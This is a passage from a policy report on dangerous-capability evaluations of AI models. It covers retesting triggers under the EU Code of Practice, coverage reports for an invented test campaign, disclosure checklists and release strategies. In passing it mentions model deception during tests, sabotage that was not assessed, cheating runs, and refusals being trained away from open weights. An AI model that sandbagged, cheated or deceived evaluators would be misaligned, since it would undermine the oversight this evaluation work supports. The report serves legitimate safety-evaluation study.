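The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed public list of such triggers. The Code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, which dates from July 2025. That text appears to be current, since the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, still uses the same numbered measures.

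Before release, a developer must explain to the EU's AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think the explanation has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples match the triggers above quite closely:

- Access to additional tools, further training or more computing at the time of use has materially changed what the model can do.
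- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Better evaluation methods have appeared, or something else suggests that the original assessment was wrong.

Including similar models is useful. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, other developers whose agents had comparable abilities would have had reason to recheck their own assessments.

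If the developer changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before offering the change to customers. For outside changes, it has a "reasonable amount of time". Developers must also update the report on their most capable models every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a better model is less than a month away, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. With public tools multiplying as fast as in Stein's data, the developer of a popular agent would struggle to claim that nothing relevant had changed.

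The Code calls for lighter automated tests between full assessments, at trigger points that each developer chooses and justifies. The trigger points can depend on elapsed time, computing power, who has access, or which tools the model can use. Two developers could therefore follow the Code and retest at quite different times. The developer also decides whether a change is material, and the Code does not specify which tests to rerun first.

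OpenAI has committed to watch for new elicitation techniques. This corresponds to the trigger for a new scaffold, but OpenAI decides the timing. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code's chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

The AI Office has begun to check what developers do after release. In its first formal requests for information, in August 2026, it asked about independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

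### Whether retesting can keep pace

Testing every new tool would be too expensive. An average of about 13,000 public tools appeared each month in Stein's data, and testing each in one configuration would cost the campaign about $40 million a month. Testing classes of tools is much cheaper. The study's taxonomy has 11 functional classes, such as running code, controlling a computer, making phone calls and dealing with other agents. But it puts calendar tools and social media tools in the same class, so a team would need to split the classes further by how much harm a tool could do.

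General-purpose tools also make the problem smaller than the number of pairs suggests. An agent with a browser and a command line can already reach many of the services that narrow tools connect to, so testing with both may have covered much of what a new tool adds. But narrow tools can still help a lot, as they did in the OSWorld-MCP tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could already control the computer with mouse and keyboard.

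Scaffolds are easier to keep up with because only a few matter at any time. Each month, the campaign could run the best new public scaffold and the previous best for $6,000. That comes to $72,000 a year, about 7% of its original $1 million budget. A tester who relied on the Code's six-month interval could be months behind, since Land submitted a system built on GPT-5.2 in the month it was assembled.

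Automated tests can run monthly, but trials with people take too long for that. The laboratory trial with novices gave participants eight weeks, and some scaffolds will be obsolete before such a trial ends. A team can instead rerun automated tests related to the same skill and repeat the human trial only if those scores jump. This approach depends on how well the automated tests predict what people can do, and for laboratory work they predict it only weakly.

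Testers cannot see all the new tools, because companies build private ones and agents increasingly write their own. Stein warns that counting public tools will stop being useful if agents make tools as they need them. A team can allow for this during the original test campaign by giving the agent a command line and enough budget to write and keep its own tools. This tests part of what later toolmakers will add, though an agent with a week will probably not build the same things as a team of programmers with a year.

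### When the weights are public

A retest is useful only if somebody can act on the result. A developer that finds a new danger in a closed model can switch off a tool in its own products, tighten its filters, limit access to customers it has vetted, or withdraw the model. The Code lists withdrawal and recall among the measures a developer must take when necessary. A developer that has published the weights can stop offering the download, but it can't delete the copies that people already have.

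A developer that releases a model's weights learns less about how people use the model. It receives no usage logs from copies running on private computers, so it has to rely on public forums, software repositories and incident reports. Users can fine-tune the model from the first day, and any later scaffold can be used with the same weights for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

The developer therefore has to allow for future gains before it publishes the weights. If later tools and scaffolds multiplied the odds of success by 2.4, as Land's system did, a model would have to score below about 38% at release to stay under a 60% danger threshold. A closed model that scored 45% could go on sale with monthly retests, but the same score would be a reason to hold back the weights. The factor of 2.4 is only a rough guide because it comes from one puzzle benchmark and a system that spent far more money.

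Releasing the model through a hosted service first gives outsiders time to find better scaffolds while the developer can still withdraw it. The Code mentions this kind of staged access as a possible safeguard. Six months of hosted use wouldn't reveal everything people will eventually build, and a hosted service usually limits fine-tuning, so the developer would still have to do its own fine-tuning tests.

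Retesting a model is still worthwhile after its weights are public. Testers can use the results to show defenders which software to fix first, warn other developers about a scaffold that works unusually well, and inform the decision about releasing the next set of weights. They can stop testing a model once a newer public model does at least as well on the same tasks with the same tools, because withdrawing the older one would then make little difference even if it were possible.

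## Reporting coverage and deciding on release

A retest shows what has changed only if testers recorded what the first campaign covered. Outsiders who judge the campaign and the people who decide whether to release the model also need this record.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, a report should include the exact model version, the safeguards that were on during testing, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty. It should also explain which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, what would prove its conclusions wrong, and whether the team settled this before testing.

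The standard is for grading reports, not tests, so a careful report of a weak evaluation can score well. Its checklist includes results under alternative conditions but not the configurations the team never tried. Readers also need a list of those configurations to judge coverage.

### A coverage report for the invented campaign

Suppose the invented campaign has finished. The team did 300 runs of each of the 200 configurations in a covering array, which included every allowed combination of three levels. It then did 3,000 runs, each in a new random configuration. Next it ran an adaptive search for 1,000 steps of 15 tasks each, and ran the best configuration three times on each of 100 new tasks. The campaign took 78,300 runs, which cost $783,000. The rest of the million dollars paid for fine-tuning, writing the new tasks and checking answers.

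| What to report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and dates | Checkpoint of 28 August; tests from 31 August to 25 September, through one provider, at the highest reasoning setting |
| Danger threshold | 60% of tasks, set before testing |
| Factors and levels | 10 prompt styles, 5 scaffolds, 12 tools, 4 budgets, 4 fine-tuning states, 5 actor types |
| Combinations ruled out | Tools in the chat loop; fine-tuning for two actor types. This leaves 9,175,600 configurations |
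| Levels merged | 10 prompt styles into 4 classes and 12 tools into 5 groups, because they looked alike. A clear difference within a group would invalidate this |
| Left out | Human users, other models, groups of agents, any setting except a sealed container |
| Configurations run | 200 in the array, up to 3,000 at random and up to 1,000 in the search, or at most 0.05% of the allowed list |
| Coverage reached | All allowed combinations of three merged levels; not measured for four or more |
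| Search budget | 15,000 runs ($150,000), starting from scaffolds public on 31 August |
| Best configuration found | Planner, worked-example prompt, two tool groups, largest budget, version trained for the task |
| Actors represented | Imitated through prompts and budgets only; at most $1 million and four weeks, with public knowledge and no laboratory |

Of the entries in a coverage report, the configuration that performed best is the most likely to help somebody misuse the model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body. The public report could then describe the configuration only as using a public scaffold and a fine-tuned model.

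The team could summarise its findings like this:

> The best configuration the team found completed 40% of 100 new tasks (95% confidence interval 31% to 50%), below the danger threshold of 60%. It had completed 10 of its 15 tasks during the search, but picking the best result from a search tends to overstate performance. In randomly chosen configurations, 3% of runs succeeded. The array covered every allowed combination of three levels, assuming that merged levels behave alike. A longer search, a newer scaffold or an actor with better data might exceed 40%. The tests did not measure uplift because no people took part.

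The confidence interval treats each task, not each attempt, as one observation. The same results could also lead to much stronger claims:

| Overstated claim | Fault |
|---|---|
| "The model cannot do the task." | It completed 40% of the tasks in one configuration. |
| "We tested all combinations of settings." | The array covers combinations of three merged levels. The team ran at most one allowed configuration in 2,000. |
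| "An extensive search found nothing above the threshold." | One configuration scored 67% on 15 tasks. The team has good reason to discount that score but should still report it. A search also sets no upper limit. |
| "Users will succeed 3% of the time." | The 3% gives every configuration equal weight. Someone who wants to succeed will look for a good one. |
| "Even well-resourced actors gain no uplift." | The tests had no human participants and no comparison group, and nobody in them had a laboratory. |
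| "The model is safe to release." | The tests covered one capability of one checkpoint, with the scaffolds of one month. |

### What published evaluations disclose

Most academic papers that test language models disclose far less than this. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to search 112,303 records for papers that evaluate such models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. The search found 18,574 papers, and they could get the full text of 4,766. They could determine which settings each paper should have reported for 3,052 of these, and only 36 (1.2%) reported them all. Most papers described their prompts, but only 21.2% of the papers on models with a reasoning mode said whether it was on, and 5.6% of those on models that can use tools said whether the model had any. Full disclosure rose from 0.6% of papers in 2023 to 3.0% in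 2026.

Gringras and Salahshoor also compared the best model tested in each paper with the best one available at the time. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and puts GPT-5 at 150. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

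The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave a date for their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay would have made the median gap 14.84 points, and assuming a year would have made it 3.83. The median gap was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index. Most papers probably lag behind, but the headline figure depends heavily on the assumed delay.

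An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested. The audit found no evidence that researchers who report failures tend to use older models. It doesn't show that a newer model would change any paper's conclusion, and it covers ordinary professional uses, not dangerous capabilities.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI. They want journals to reject papers that omit the exact model version, the scope of the claim or the reasoning mode. Reporting all three would take about two sentences. The checklist's separate specification lists the model version and test date instead, and they haven't yet reconciled the two. The test date seems worth requiring, since missing dates made the gap they studied so hard to measure.

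### Disclosing the scaffold

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* asks for a "Harness Card" with every agent score. The card has seven parts: running limits, tools, handling of context, retries, logging, checks on the output, and permissions. The paper argues that among models of similar ability, the scaffold often affects long tasks more than the model does. To test this, the researchers ran three models with three scaffolds on 100 coding tasks, twice each. These are the percentages solved:

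| | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The improved scaffold compresses the history and retries failed tool calls. The full scaffold also checks its own work and can return to an earlier state. The variance between scaffolds averaged 7.8 times the variance between models.

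That ratio depends heavily on the design of the experiment. The researchers chose models that were almost level on a coding leaderboard and scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate, so a large ratio was likely. The order of the models also changed between scaffolds, but some of the leads were tiny. With the improved scaffold, Kimi led GPT-5.4 by half a point, or one run in 200. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal to the full scaffold are more convincing. The whole grid cost about $216, so testers can easily afford to use more than one scaffold on tasks like these.

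The paper accepts that having everyone use the same scaffold is a valid way to compare models, but points out that any standard scaffold will suit some models better than others. It also addresses the objection that separating the model from the scaffold is artificial because users get them as one product. People choosing a product can ignore the distinction, the paper argues, but people comparing models can't. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the combination matters most, and readers still need to know which combination the team tested.

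Disclosure also doesn't stop a developer from choosing the scaffold that suits its purposes, and the paper leaves this problem open. A developer would choose the highest-scoring scaffold for a leaderboard but might prefer a weak one for a safety test, and it could still describe the weak one accurately on the card. A Harness Card for a safety test should therefore also list the other scaffolds the team tried and their scores.

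### A good report and the EU's requirements

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes closer to a full account. Its estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes has a confidence interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR names the scaffolds and the token budget, and says it assessed neither alignment nor the risk that the model would sabotage work inside the developer's lab. A section on how the conclusions could be wrong gives the size of several effects. For example, counting cheating runs as successes would raise the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR also says its search for faulty tasks was biased because it looked only at failed runs, so removing the tasks it found could only raise the score.

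The report leaves out some evidence that its conclusion relies on. OpenAI gave METR confidential information related to the assumptions behind its projection. Readers know this information exists but can't check it.

According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimize under-elicitation and deception by the model. They must also match the elicitation to the abilities of likely misusers and to the model's expected use, for example by adapting the computing budget, scaffold, tools, fine-tuning and prompts. These examples include most of the factors in the invented campaign.

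The Code's general principles, reproduced in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), allow less advanced methods if these can conclusively rule out a serious risk. A developer of a small, weak model could use this exception, but not one whose model scores 40% at best against a threshold of 60%. A company that doesn't sign the Code can show in other ways that it complies with the law. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET thinks the Code may also shape what people expect of developers outside Europe.

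The Future of Life Institute also compared the requirement with the published reports of eight developers. One entry, for example, lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and results for five attempts per question in some weapons-related tests. These details help a reader judge how hard the developer tried in the configurations it ran, but they don't show which configurations it skipped.

### Releasing on a negative result

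The developer in the invented campaign must decide what to do with a best score of 40%, a threshold of 60% and a list of untested configurations. It can release the model if the score is far enough below the threshold to allow for what the tests missed. Ordinary users then get the model without extra restrictions, and outsiders can check the reasoning. This works well when the gap is wide, as it was for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose measured time horizon was about a seventh of the 20 hours that METR still considers too short for catastrophic risk.

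The gap in the invented campaign is too narrow for that. Adding the margin taken from coding benchmarks raises 40% to 69%, while the smaller one from cybersecurity raises it to 51%. The choice of margin therefore decides the release, and the team should publish it before testing starts because a team that has seen the score will be tempted to pick the smaller one. McCaslin and colleagues also want reports to state how long the team had to interpret the results before deployment, which would show whether a bad result could still have delayed the launch.

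If the margin is too small, the developer has released a dangerous model without the safeguards it would otherwise have built. It can add them later to a hosted model, but not to published weights. The clearest sign that the margin is too small is an outside result that uses it up. For example, if someone else's new scaffold raises the score from 40% to 55%, the odds of success grow by a factor of 1.8, which exceeds the cybersecurity margin of 1.6. An earlier sign is that the developer keeps finding reasons to accept a smaller margin for each new model.

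### Assuming the capability is there

A developer can also assume that the model has the dangerous capability until the developer can show otherwise. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run programs, as "High" in biology. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help novices enough to meet that threshold. In February 2026, it did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity.

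In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls. On 1 September it announced that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold and that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, according to Axios. The pause began more than three weeks before the classification. A developer that waited for proof would have worked under weaker controls during that time.

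Under this approach, gaps in coverage no longer count in favour of release. The people it hinders are mostly legitimate users, such as virologists and security engineers whose ordinary questions look suspicious. The developer also has to test its safeguards, and those tests can miss cases too, because people can rephrase a request, split it between accounts or take part of it to another model. The approach doesn't work for models with published weights, since users can train the refusals away.

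A developer that already assumes High may also see less reason to keep measuring. Measuring less would be a mistake, because OpenAI went from its first High classification in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in about seven months. A report should say that the developer "treated the model as High", because that wording describes a decision rather than a test result.

The approach is failing if testers or misuse investigators find that people still get the dangerous help despite the safeguards. It is also failing if a model classified as High gets the same safeguards, launch date and customers as it would have without the precautionary label.

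### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer first gives a small group access to a hosted model, then gradually extends access if monitoring finds no serious problems. Real users bring tools, scaffolds and purposes that the testers didn't think of, and the developer can still withdraw the model. Staged release is the only one of the three approaches that directly adds coverage after the testing campaign ends.

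A limited first release provides less evidence of safety than its number of users suggests. Suppose the first stage has 10,000 sessions and no incidents. By the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of sessions, the developer can be 95% confident that the incident rate is below 0.03%, provided the monitoring catches everything. At ten million sessions, that rate would still allow up to 3,000 incidents. The first customers are also a poor sample if the developer vetted them, because it will have tried to exclude the people it worries about most. The developer would therefore have little evidence to support going from ten thousand sessions to ten million in one step. Growing tenfold at each stage would give it two more chances to notice a problem.

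Staged release delays the benefits for everyone outside the first group and gives large, well-connected companies a head start. Monitoring requires the developer to inspect customers' conversations, which some customers won't accept, and it misses what an actor does with another company's model or an open one. The developer should worry if it first hears of misuse from a victim, a journalist or another company, because its own monitoring should have found it. It should also worry if every stage ends on its planned date, whatever the logs contain.

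The three approaches can be combined. In the invented campaign, the developer could reasonably treat the capability as present, offer a hosted version with safeguards, widen access to it in stages and keep the weights private. It could justify relaxing the safeguards if another round with better scaffolds and longer fine-tuning left the best score below 31%, because a score that low stays under the threshold even with the larger margin.
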